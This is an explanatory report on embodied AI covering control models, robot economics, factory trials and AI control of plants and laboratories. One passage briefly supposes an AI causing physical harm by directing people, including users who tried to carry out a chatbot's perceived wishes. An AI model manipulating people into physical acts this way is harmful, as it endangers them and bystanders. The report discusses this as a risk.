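# Advanced AI in robots and physical infrastructure: the incentives, the timeline and the risks

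## What embodied AI is

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine it controls, such as a robot arm on a packing line, a driverless car, a drone, a two-legged robot or a whole laboratory. These systems all run the same loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, software computes what to do next, motors or valves carry it out, and the sensors register the result. A chatbot on its own has no such loop. It takes in text and produces text, which affects the world only when a person or another program acts on it.

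Roboticists have built machines with loops of this kind for decades, so the idea is much older than the name. In *Embodied AI*, a survey of risks and policy gaps, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) concede that the term is partly a marketing technique for setting recent work apart from traditional robotics. But recent work does differ in that engineers now adapt large neural networks, like those behind chatbots, to drive motors. These networks already hold a great deal of general knowledge from internet text and images.

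Perlo and colleagues define embodied AI as systems that are grounded in the physical world and "learn through perception and action". They place it in the overlap between classical robots, which have bodies but often little autonomy, and AI agents, which have autonomy but usually no body. Read strictly, the learning requirement would exclude a robot that was fully trained before sale and never updated, though hardly anyone would want to exclude it. The definition at the top therefore requires only sensing, acting and control by an AI. "AI" here means software that responds to a situation by drawing on its training or working out what to do, rather than by following a rule an engineer wrote for that exact case.

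### Fixed programs, remote operators and human hands

People most often confuse embodied AI with the ordinary industrial robot. Factories worldwide had about 5 million of these in operation in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the yearly count by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The IFR follows the international standard, which defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". An axis is one direction or joint in which the arm can move. The definition does not require a camera, let alone judgement. A welding arm on a car line can run through the same stored positions thousands of times a day, and if a door panel arrives ten centimetres out of place, the arm still moves to those positions and misses the panel.

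Robots that move through stored positions work well where a factory can keep everything in a fixed place. They work badly for packing online orders, where the items vary, the packaging deforms and the workflow keeps changing. A customer of Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for controlling robots, says traditional automation was too rigid for this job. The claim comes from a testimonial on the company's own page, but the reasoning holds up. The difference is in the software, since the same robot arm can run either a stored program or a neural network.

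Teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance, is harder to spot. The operator watches a camera feed and moves a set of controllers, and the robot copies the movements. On video the result can look exactly like autonomy. This is particularly relevant to humanoids (robots of roughly human shape), because most of their current applications are specialised and often need a human teleoperator, according to the federation's service-robot release, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). A teleoperated humanoid that folds a shirt shows that its hands and motors are good enough for the task, but provides no evidence about its software. Developers also use teleoperation to make training data, by recording the operator's movements together with the camera images to give a network an example to imitate.

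AI-directed human labour is physical work done by people who follow an AI's instructions in real time. For example, a technician wearing a headset camera and an earpiece might turn whichever valve the AI names. Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety research, argues that AI would still have to rely mostly on people to cause physical harm, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to cooperate. People can refuse, misunderstand or call the police. But AI-directed labour needs no progress in robotics, and Coefficient Giving notes that some users have already come to believe a chatbot was sentient and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes.

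### From an instruction to a joint movement

Much recent work on robot arms uses a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and instructions and outputs robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, from Physical Intelligence, in enough detail to follow it from end to end. Suppose someone tells the robot to clean up the kitchen.

The input has three parts: recent images from several cameras (some on the robot's base, some on its wrists), the current position of every joint, and the text of the instruction. "Clean up the kitchen" is too coarse to act on, so a second network of the same design turns it into a next step such as "open the fridge door". A person can supply that step instead. The text still doesn't specify how to grip the handle, so the system can also use an image generator to draw what each camera should show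 once the step is complete. It then adds these images to the prompt with the text.

All of this goes into the backbone, a network of about 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that began as an ordinary model for images and text. The backbone converts pixels and words into internal features, which are long lists of numbers that encode what is in the scene and what the instruction calls for. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, reads those features and produces an action chunk. This is a short run of future commands,

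A = (a₁, a₂, …, a_H),

in which each a is a set of targets for the joints or for the gripper, one set per time step. Motor controllers then drive the joints to the targets. Often the robot carries out only the first part of the chunk before the cameras supply fresh images and the whole computation starts again.

In *Rho* (2026), another model of this type, each command can hold up to 32 numbers, and the same interface serves one arm or several. Planning a chunk of movements at a time, instead of a single one, can reduce the build-up of small errors.

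How a network should output movement is a design choice. Some models cut the range of possible movements into discrete tokens and predict them one after another, much as a chatbot predicts words, while a growing number generate continuous values with an action expert, as *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets out. The usual method for continuous values is flow matching, and its mathematics is short. During training, the developers take a chunk A from a demonstration and a chunk of pure random noise ε of the same size, and blend them:

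A^τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA, with τ running from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all demonstration).

The network receives the blend, the value of τ and the features of the scene, and training pushes its output towards A − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration. At run time there is no demonstration. The system draws fresh noise, computes a direction, moves the chunk a short way along it, and repeats. *ScaleVLA* (2026) does this in four steps. Take a single joint angle that starts, by chance, at 80 degrees in a situation where the demonstrations have it at 20. The direction is −60, and four quarter-steps bring the angle to 65, 50, 35 and finally 20. (Real systems rescale the numbers first, and the network's estimate of the direction shifts along the way.)

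Flow matching starts from noise because most tasks have more than one good solution. If half the demonstrators reached around a bottle on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average would drive the hand straight into the bottle. With flow matching, some random starts end on the left and others on the right. The drawback is that the same robot in front of the same scene can move differently on two runs because, as *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) points out, the starting noise alone determines the chunk once the inputs and settings are fixed.

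### On the robot or in a data centre

None of this computation has to happen inside the robot. At two bytes per parameter, π0.7's roughly 5 billion parameters take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card. *ScaleVLA* has 552 billion parameters, which take up about 1.1 terabytes and require a rack of servers. Since October 2026 Physical Intelligence has offered its models to customers as a cloud service for their own robots. The company seems to work the same way internally. A blog post, *The Cloud Ate the Robot* (2026), quotes one of its co-founders as saying that the model sits in a data centre for almost all of the company's robot evaluations, including coffee-making and laundry.

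A robot that has to wait for a distant server before each movement will jerk or drop things. Action chunks solve much of this problem, because the controller can carry out the current chunk while the server computes the next one, as in *ScaleVLA*. One data centre can control many robots this way, but a robot that loses its connection can only finish its current chunk, unless its makers have given it an onboard fallback.

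### The forms, and how many there are

Embodied AI takes many forms, and the familiar ones sell in very different numbers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate 2025 production as follows.

| Form | Made in 2025 | Main uses or buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | mostly household vacuum cleaners |
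| Drones | about 16 million | military use, surveillance, delivery pilots |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | electronics and car factories |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | inspection, security, surveillance |
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | mostly research and marketing |

The table leaves out two forms of embodied AI. One is the road vehicle, where software takes over the driver's job in a machine that existed long before the AI. The other is the building or plant run by AI. Its "body" is a set of sensors, pumps, fans, valves and cranes fixed in place across a site, and none of it has to look like a robot. This group also includes automated laboratories, where the AI chooses an experiment and arms and liquid-handling machines carry it out.

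The totals include machines that no AI controls. Many of the arms repeat stored programs, many of the drones have a human pilot, and a cheap robot vacuum may follow a few simple rules about what to do when it hits a wall. The number of machines controlled by AI in the sense used here must be well below the sum of the column, but we can't tell from these estimates how far below. The most advanced software is not limited to one kind of machine. Researchers now build vision-language-action models for drones as well as for two-armed robots, and *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reviews both.

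IFR's figures for 2025, published in September 2026, mostly agree with Epoch AI's. IFR counted more than 600,000 new industrial robots, and the release on LiveNews.co.nz gives 34.2 million consumer robots and almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. The figures differ for humanoids, with about 7,000 in IFR's count and 16,000 in Epoch AI's. Most of that gap is probably due to definitions. IFR counted only full-size humanoids, taller than 140 centimetres and meant for commercial work beyond research and entertainment. It also did not scale up its sample of 238 suppliers to the whole industry. The lower number is more useful for questions about robots doing jobs.

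Both figures are already out of date. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). IDC, another market researcher, put China's shipments in the first half of the year at over 19,000, or 77.9% of the world total, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). That implies a little over 24,000 worldwide, close to the 22,000 or so implied by Counterpoint's figures. DIGITIMES reports that shops, theme parks and public venues account for most of the growth, which suggests that many of the new humanoids are used to greet people.

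### For and against the human shape

Humanoids get much of the attention, although they are a tiny share of all robots. The argument for them is that people have built the world around their own bodies. Stairs, door handles, shelves, ladders and screwdrivers are designed for someone of a certain height with two arms and two hands. A robot of that shape could in principle go wherever a worker goes, use the same tools and switch between jobs without the site being rebuilt. If one design could do many jobs, its maker could also produce it in large numbers. Another argument is that the internet is full of videos of people doing things, which could serve as training data, and human movements should transfer most easily to a humanlike body.

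However, the federation points out in its release that humanoids are expensive to train and maintain, that safety standards for them still need work, and that buyers, especially in industry, have little commercial reason to choose them. Legs offer little benefit on a factory floor, which is flat and which the owner can rearrange. They also add weight and many extra joints, each with its own motor and gears, and a two-legged robot that loses power tends to fall over, while a wheeled one stops. Humanlike hands may be unnecessary too, at least at first. Denain and Rivière observe that warehousing and light manufacturing do not need full hand dexterity, and that Physical Intelligence has achieved high-precision work with simple grippers.

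The data argument has also weakened somewhat. Ai and colleagues include first-person human video in π0.7's training, alongside data from many kinds of robot. They report that the model folded a T-shirt on a robot for which they had no laundry data, and did it as well as expert teleoperators did on their first attempts with that robot. If skills transfer between bodies this readily, a developer can collect enough data without settling on one body. The human shape looks easiest to justify in places that nobody will rebuild for robots, such as old houses with narrow stairs. In a new warehouse, a robot with arms on a wheeled base probably does the same work and costs less.

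### Hard cases

A thermostat has the loop of sensing and acting, because it measures the temperature and controls the boiler. It isn't AI, though, because a single fixed rule determines everything it does. An office tower qualifies as embodied AI if a trained model reads the weather forecast and the building's occupancy sensors and sets several hundred valves. A household thermostat that learns when the family gets up is a borderline case, but the classification matters little because the device can only turn the heating on or off.

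A driverless car is embodied AI, and Perlo and colleagues count it as such, but remote assistance can affect whether the AI is in control. If a worker in a control room steers the car around a burst water main, the car is teleoperated for those minutes. If the worker only marks which lane is open and the software steers, the AI is still in control. The same distinction applies to robots with arms. Ai and colleagues describe a person coaching π0.7 aloud, step by step, through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. This was not teleoperation, because the model produced the joint movements.

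A chatbot that can redirect a delivery drone in flight forms an embodied AI system together with the drone, even if a separate autopilot sets the rotor speeds. π0.7 splits the work in much the same way, with one network naming the next step and another moving the joints. If the chatbot has only bought a delivery from a company that happens to fly drones, it controls the aircraft no more than any other customer does. A chatbot that hires a human courier is not embodied AI either, because the courier watches the traffic, picks the route and carries the parcel. This is AI-directed human labour if the chatbot guides the courier through the building, turn by turn, over the phone. It is only a purchase if the chatbot places an order and later receives a delivery notice.

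## Why firms would put AI in machines: the cost of an hour's work

A firm that pays people to move boxes will buy a robot if the robot moves the same boxes for less. Most of the commercial argument for embodied AI builds on this comparison. It assumes that a robot can do a task that a worker does now, to the standard the job requires; that robots get cheaper as makers produce more of them; that each robot lasts long enough to spread its price over many hours of work; and that regulators, insurers and, in some places, unions allow the buyer to use it.

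All four premises have to hold at once. A warehouse has no use for a robot that handles parcels well but breaks down every week, or for one that runs reliably but drops one parcel in ten. Optimistic estimates tend to start with falling cost because it is the easiest premise to quantify.

### The hourly-cost formula

A buyer can compare a robot with a worker by working out what it costs to get one human hour's worth of work from the machine:

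hourly cost = ((price + lifetime maintenance) / lifetime working hours + energy + computing + supervision) / speed relative to a person

Energy, computing and supervision are in dollars per hour of running time. Working hours exclude time spent charging or waiting for a spare part. Speed is the amount of acceptable work the robot does in an hour divided by the amount a person does. The whole sum is divided by speed because a robot that works at half a person's speed needs two hours of electricity, computing and supervision to do what a person does in one. Mistakes lower speed too, so a robot that moves as fast as a person but spoils one part in ten has a speed of at most 0.9, and less if each spoiled part stops the line.

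Supervision is easy to overlook, but it can be the largest part of a robot's hourly cost. If a technician who costs $40 an hour looks after eight robots, supervision adds $5 an hour to the cost of each. If the technician has to stand next to a single robot, it adds the full $40, as much as the firm would pay the technician to do the job.

### Todd's estimate

The best-known worked example is from January 2025. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, took $100,000 as the cost of a humanoid and supposed that makers were producing perhaps 10,000 a year. Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, then applied a learning curve, the regular fall in unit cost each time cumulative production doubles. For solar panels the fall was about 20% per doubling. After n doublings at that rate,

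cost = $100,000 × 0.8ⁿ

A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls to about 11% of its starting level (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107), or about $10,000, which is roughly what it costs to make a car. A learning curve is strictly based on all the units ever made, whereas Todd uses the number made per year. The two give similar answers when output grows fast, because most of the robots in existence are then recent.

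Spread over three years of continuous work, or 26,280 hours, the $10,000 purchase price comes to $0.38 an hour, which Todd rounds to $0.40. Todd allows a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, which doubles the hardware cost. Electricity adds only three cents an hour for a robot that draws 0.3 kilowatts at $0.10 a kilowatt-hour. Computing was the largest cost at the time. Todd assumed that a robot's AI would process 180,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) an hour, which cost about $10 with OpenAI's most expensive model of the day. Todd expected this cost to fall by a factor of three each year and become negligible within six years, which would bring the total under $1 an hour.

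Todd thinks the cost of a humanoid might eventually fall by another factor of ten, to $1,000, because it contains about a tenth of the material in a car. Todd then doubles that figure because the parts for fine movement may stay hard to make. At $2,000 per robot, an hour of robot work would cost about $0.20 in total. On these estimates, workers in rich countries cost 10 to 100 times more than robots. Todd concludes that demand would be enormous and that converted car factories could perhaps supply a billion robots a year.

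Todd mentions that estimates of the learning rate in other industries run from 5% to 40% per doubling. Ten doublings would bring the $100,000 robot down to about $60,000 at 5%, and to about $600 at 40%, so 20% is a reasonable middle guess inside a hundredfold range. A learning curve also needs someone to buy the expensive early robots, and so far most of those buyers have not wanted factory labour. In the first half of 2026, entertainment and performance took 33.6% of humanoids shipped, and data production and research another 27%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026). Manufacturing took 12.8% and warehousing and logistics 4.9%, or about 3,900 machines together. This may not matter much for the learning curve, since a maker gets the same practice at winding motors whether the robot will dance or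 sort parcels.

Some humanoid robots were already priced far below $100,000 when Todd wrote. Unitree, a Chinese maker, launched its G1 humanoid in 2024 at $16,000 and the smaller R1 in 2025 at $5,900. Both are much shorter than an adult, and neither comes with working hands at that price. The most quoted price for a full-size humanoid is a forecast. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that Elon Musk has predicted Tesla's Optimus could cost as little as $20,000, with public sales possible by the end of 2027.

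### A robot that wears out in a month

Todd's hardware figure assumes that a robot works non-stop for three years, which no humanoid has been shown to do. Suppose instead that a $30,000 robot wears out after a month of continuous running, or about 720 hours. The hardware then costs about $42 an hour, before electricity, computing and repairs. If the robot works at half a person's speed, the hardware costs about $83 for the work a person does in an hour. The comparison below assumes no supervision in any case.

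| Case | Price | Working life | Hardware and maintenance per hour | Energy and computing per hour | Speed | Cost of a human hour's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd's starting numbers | $100,000 | 3 years | $7.61 | $10.03 | 1 | $17.64 |
| After ten doublings and six years | $10,000 | 3 years | $0.76 | $0.04 | 1 | $0.80 |
| Todd's cheapest robot | $2,000 | 3 years | $0.15 | $0.04 | 1 | about $0.20 |
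| Short-lived robot | $30,000 | 1 month | $41.67 | left out | 1 | $42 |
| Short-lived and slow | $30,000 | 1 month | $41.67 | left out | 0.5 | $83 |

The top row shows that even a $100,000 robot would cost less per hour than many factory workers in rich countries, if it lasted three years and matched a person's work. So the purchase price can't be the main thing holding firms back. How long a robot lasts, how fast it works and how much supervision it needs matter more at present, and all of them depend on how good the robot is.

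Todd's allowance for maintenance looks low. Todd starts from cars, which can easily cost 10% of their price per year to maintain, and raises the figure to 33% for robots. But a private car runs for perhaps an hour a day, and this robot runs for 24. If wear follows running time, 10% becomes 240% a year, or $72,000 over the life of a $10,000 robot. The hardware then costs about $3.10 an hour, which is four times Todd's figure but still a small fraction of a wage. A cheap robot can therefore be worth using even if repairs cost far more than expected, provided someone can do them quickly and on site.

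In a less extreme case, a robot costs $30,000, needs $10,000 of repairs and lasts 5,000 hours, which comes to $8 an hour. Computing adds $2 an hour and the robot's share of a technician adds $5, for a total of $15. If the robot works at 70% of human speed, it costs about $21.50 to do what a person does in an hour. Whether a firm would buy it depends on the country, and probably on how hard it is to find staff for the night shift.

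### Does cheaper AI mean cheaper robots?

Todd's threefold yearly fall in computing cost now looks too cautious for AI in general. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, Todd's $10 would fall to about six cents after two years, compared with $1.11 at his own rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower fall of 5 to 10 times a year. It puts the part that comes from better algorithms at about threefold, which matches Todd's figure, as he counted only algorithms.

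Robot control may not follow the same curve, for several reasons. None of the five benchmarks involves moving anything. Roodman and Bye also find that the rate varies by subject, from 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics down to 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. More importantly, they track the cost of a level of performance that some model has already reached. That cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches the level, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. No model can yet do most factory jobs to a human standard, so competition cannot yet drive down the cost of that performance. Developers may well spend each saving on larger models, and *ScaleVLA* is already about a hundred times the size of π0.7.

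Robots also need their answers on time, which makes it harder to process requests together. A server saves money by batching requests, because it reads the model's parameters from memory once for the whole batch. An exam question can be held for a second until others arrive, but a robot handling a glass needs its next movements on time. A data centre that serves hundreds of robots can still batch their requests to some extent, and action chunks allow it some extra time. A robot that runs the model on its own onboard computer can't share a batch with other robots. Its owner has to buy a chip, and Roodman and Bye find that the price of computing falls only a sixth as fast as the price of AI. For computing, that is a compound fall of about 1.5-fold a year.

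These doubts matter less than they may seem to, because current robot models are small. π0.7 fits on one good graphics card. If such a card rents for $2 an hour and serves a single robot, computing is already well below Todd's $10 an hour. A forecast of $0.20 an hour would then be far too low, but the difference would hardly matter to a firm comparing the robot with a $30 wage.

### What carmakers' trials have found

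Car plants have run the most closely watched trials of humanoids. The longest account comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where a robot called Figure 02 took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture for welding. The robot's maker, Figure AI, reports more than 1,250 hours of running time, more than 90,000 parts loaded and ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. The project took 11 months and used two robots, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025).

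Figure AI also lists its targets for the job, which were a full cycle of three parts in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, more than 99% of cycles correct in each shift, and no human interventions. The company does not report how often the robot met them. As a rough check on speed, 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours is 72 parts an hour, or 24 cycles, which averages 150 seconds per cycle. The target pace is about 43 cycles an hour, so the robot completed a little more than half as many as the target implies. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with the robot, since production lines pause for other reasons and a robot can't load a fixture that is still full.

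Uptime is harder to judge, because the reported running time could come from one robot or two. Six months of ten-hour weekday shifts comes to about 1,300 hours, so one robot could have worked almost every shift, or two could have shared them. Figure AI says that hardware failures were minimal and that the forearm failed most often, because it fits three directions of movement, wiring and heat into a small space. The company redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. Tesla has also had durability problems with Optimus.

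Figure AI then retired the whole Figure 02 fleet because Figure 03 was ready. If the two robots at BMW had cost $100,000 each and done no other work, their hardware would have cost $160 per hour worked. It would be unfair to judge a pilot by that figure, but for some years each new model will be so much better than the last that robots may be replaced long before their motors wear out. Buyers who expect this will want to lease.

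BMW Group describes the trial as proof of "measurable added value" but publishes no measurement of it. In June 2026, Torka announced the next job in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, again without figures for speed or savings. Figure 03 takes unsorted components out of large containers and arranges them on a trolley in the order assembly workers need them. An automated tugger train or a wheeled transport robot then takes the parts away, and people install them. BMW describes humanoids only as a "complement to existing automation".

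Two months later Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at BMW's American manufacturing arm, told the New York Times that the robots are "still slower than humans" but that development was moving quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. Mercedes is testing Apptronik's humanoids on sorting and handling components, and Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, plans to use its robots to organise parts for assembly workers. All of these jobs are at the edge of the assembly line, where a slow robot delays fewer people.

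Chinese trials show similar but slightly better results. Xiaomi says that humanoids at its car plant succeed 98% of the time at a station that handles self-tapping nuts, one percentage point behind people, and 90% of the time at sorting console covers and folding bins, according to Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026). At a 90% success rate, a robot that handled one item a minute would fail six times an hour. If each failure took two minutes of a $40-an-hour worker's time, supervision would cost $8 an hour. At 98%, it would cost $1.60. The last few percentage points are therefore worth more to the buyer than a large cut in the robot's price.

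Unitree, a robot maker, began working with car factories in 2024. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, admits that its robots there do only simple assembly, work less efficiently than people and need retraining for each new task, Gasgoo reports. Speed of movement is clearly not the problem, since a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's record.

XPeng, another Chinese carmaker, plans to start building its Iron humanoid in January 2027, and TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026) mentions showrooms as the place where it will work. XPeng may have chosen showrooms because of disappointing results in its own factories. Auto24's *Гуманоїди не вивозять* (2026) says that XPeng tried Iron in production for over a year and found it uneconomic, partly because the mechanical fingers wore out so fast. This is a third-hand account of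 reporting by Nikkei Asia, so the details could be wrong.

No carmaker in these trials has publicly reported saving money. Companies sometimes keep good results secret, but these had every reason to advertise a large saving. Most likely, the trials have not yet saved anything and the firms are paying to learn. They clearly expect a return eventually. Tesla stopped making two car models in part of its California factory to free space for Optimus, and Carscoops reported in July 2026 that GM grades its suppliers on how many workers they replace with robots.

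### The rival is a simple machine and a person

The calculations so far compare the cost of a robot with a worker's wage. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks this is the wrong comparison. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra published by Asterisk magazine, he argues that firms don't buy more humanoids now because a simpler robot can usually do 90% of the task and is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair. A person just has to set a box of parts next to it so that it doesn't have to walk.

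The objection is strong, as a simple example shows. Suppose that a bolted-down arm costs $2 an hour to run and needs a person for five minutes of each hour. At a wage of $30 an hour, those five minutes cost $2.50, so the arm and the person together cost $4.50 an hour. A humanoid that does the whole job for $10 an hour is much cheaper than a human worker but more expensive than the arm with its helper. To compete, it has to cost less than $4.50 an hour, and that figure falls with every improvement in simple machines. MIT News quotes Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, calling humanoids "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". GM is testing robots that have arms and hands but no legs.

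In Auto Express' *Your next BMW could be built by a humanoid robot…*, Michael Nikolaides, BMW's head of process management and digitalisation, replies with the usual case for the human shape, that it fits wherever people already work. *Humanoid robots 'the future' of car making, says BMW* explains that robots have become cheap while redesigning an assembly line remains expensive, so it now makes financial sense to fit the robot to the line. When a robot cost millions, it made sense to fit the line to the robot. The bolted-down arm in the example needs an engineer to design its station, and the next station needs another design. That engineering doesn't get cheaper with volume in the way a mass-produced robot does. With engineering included, the arm may cost several times what its maker charges, and it is worth little when the product changes.

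This reply is strongest for short production runs and old buildings. If a line will make the same part for seven years, the firm can recover the cost of a custom station, and engineers in car plants automated most of the easy stations decades ago.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, gives a more general answer based on how mental work was automated. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, with special methods for each. Then models trained on a very broad range of text took on coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. Cotra expects physical work to follow that pattern, with special machines for the easy tasks and general-purpose robots for the rest. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a general language model costs nothing to copy, while every general robot carries motors and joints that most of its jobs don't use. But Lee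 partly concedes the point, saying that cheap, reliable humanoids with bad hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs.

Lee accepts that the cost of manufacturing robots will fall quite predictably once production takes off, but this learning curve doesn't resolve the problem of repair. How long an elbow motor will last is harder to predict, and a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because one motor has worn down is not economically viable, however cheaply it was made. Cotra asks whether a clear production trend should simply be extrapolated, as for solar panels. Solar panels have no moving parts, though, so the comparison is generous to a machine with dozens of joints.

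### Robots that worked and spread slowly

Lee's favourite example is the delivery robots of a company called Starship, which Lee went to see at George Mason University in Virginia six years before the debate. Each was a box on wheels that drove along the pavement at four miles an hour and brought people lunch. They worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

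Lee does not know exactly why, but suggests that the causes are the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, the human labour needed to maintain them, and thin margins. A rough calculation shows that thin margins are plausible. If each delivery earns a few dollars and a $40-an-hour worker spends five minutes on it, freeing a stuck wheel or swapping a battery, that labour costs $3.33 per delivery.

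The case is evidence that a working prototype does not lead quickly to mass use. It is weaker evidence about factories, where an hour of labour is worth far more than a sandwich delivery and a robot's surroundings stay the same from day to day. Lee also points to Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, which has working technology but still needs years to build vehicles and win approval city by city. Waymo is the better parallel in one respect, because it shows how getting approval adds to the time needed to make the technology work.

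Todd accepts much of this. Institutions may require a robot to be safer than a person before they let it do a person's job, as they have with self-driving cars, and Todd thinks this could hold back demand for some years. A strong backlash could also lead to bans on robots in many uses. In car plants, managers talk about filling repetitive jobs that nobody wants, but labour representatives expect fewer workers, and neither the formula nor the learning curve accounts for strikes.

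### Machines that are already there

A firm can avoid most of these problems if it already owns the machine. Power plants, pumps, cranes and haul trucks exist in great numbers, and AI can take control of them without anyone building a new machine. The price in the formula then covers only sensors, software and integration. Few people work the valves of a modern plant and their wages are a minor cost, so the gain comes from using less energy or getting more output from expensive equipment.

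Data centre cooling is the classic case. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe neural networks that predicted how pump and fan settings would affect energy use. At first, human operators carried out the system's recommendations. Two years later Google gave it direct control, as Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the results of possible actions and picked the set that would use the least energy within safety limits. A local controller checked each action before it took effect, and operators could take back control at any time. Energy savings averaged about 30%.

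Google reported those results from its own buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru, Voicu et al., 2022) describes a more careful test at two other facilities, where a learned controller achieved smaller savings of about 9% and 13% compared with the existing rule-based one. A 10% saving is still attractive when it requires no new equipment. A site that spends $10 million a year on electricity for cooling would save $1 million a year for the price of a software project.

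Driverless mines show the value of extra hours. The mining company Rio Tinto reported that in 2017 each of its driverless trucks in Western Australia ran about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. A driverless truck doesn't stop for shift changes or meals, and when a truck costs millions of dollars the idle time is expensive. Mines also avoid the permission problem to a large degree. The company owns the roads, decides who may use them and can keep people on foot away from the trucks. (Much of the control in those trucks followed mapped routes and fixed rules, so they are a borderline case of AI.)

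On power grids, the measured gains from AI come mostly from prediction. Google and DeepMind said in 2019 that forecasting wind farms' output 36 hours ahead had raised the value of that wind power by roughly 20%, because the farms could promise deliveries in advance. The AI did this without controlling any equipment itself. Grid operators have good reason to let AI advise them long before they let it control the grid, because automatic controllers using fixed rules have balanced supply and demand for decades, and a bad action can black out a region.

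Laboratories fall in between, since firms have to buy robot arms but can design the whole room around them. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone, Gusev and colleagues, 2020) describes a wheeled robot with one arm that moved freely around an ordinary laboratory at the University of Liverpool. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, and software chose each batch using earlier results. The best mixture it found was six times as active at producing hydrogen from water as the starting ones. No student could keep up that pace, but the robot could only repeat one kind of experiment.

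Fast experiments are worth less if the software analyses the results incorrectly. Szymanski, Rendy, Fei and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that their automated laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu, Stiles and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the materials was new and that the mistaken claims came largely from errors in the automated analysis.

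### Would it pay to automate a chip plant?

Chip plants are already among the most automated factories in the world, and Cotra and Lee disagree about whether the remaining work is worth automating. Clara Collier, who moderated their debate, suggested that the incentive must be far clearer than for sidewalk robots. Lee was not sure. Automation would save the owner the salaries of thousands of workers, but Lee questioned why replacing them would be hugely profitable if labor is not what limits the plant's output.

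Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more chip plants. AI companies already strain the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips, and Cotra expects demand to outgrow it further within a year or two. Collier adds that a shortage of trained people comes up whenever Americans discuss bringing chip production home. If AI and robots could do their work, the industry could expand faster and in more places.

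Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable but doubts that physical labour is what prevents them. Lee thinks most routine tasks in the plants are probably automated already. People remain because machines break, sometimes at night, and because they know things nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault. A robot with excellent hands would not have that knowledge. Cotra replies that developers could train AI on these tasks, since doing so would be profitable, and that a generally capable system could learn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. Lee accepts that people will try this.

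TSMC's accounts fit both positions. In 2024 the company had revenue of about $90 billion and a little over 80,000 employees, which is more than $1 million per employee. Payroll is therefore small relative to revenue, as Lee suspects, and a plant owner would gain little from cutting it. But with so much revenue per employee, any delay caused by a staff shortage is extremely expensive. In 2023 TSMC delayed opening its first Arizona plant by about a year and blamed a shortage of skilled workers to install equipment. An AI that could have shortened that delay would have been worth far more than the installers' wages. Cotra and Lee leave open whether it would have needed hands, or only the knowledge to guide less experienced people through the installation.

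## Why households and governments would want robots

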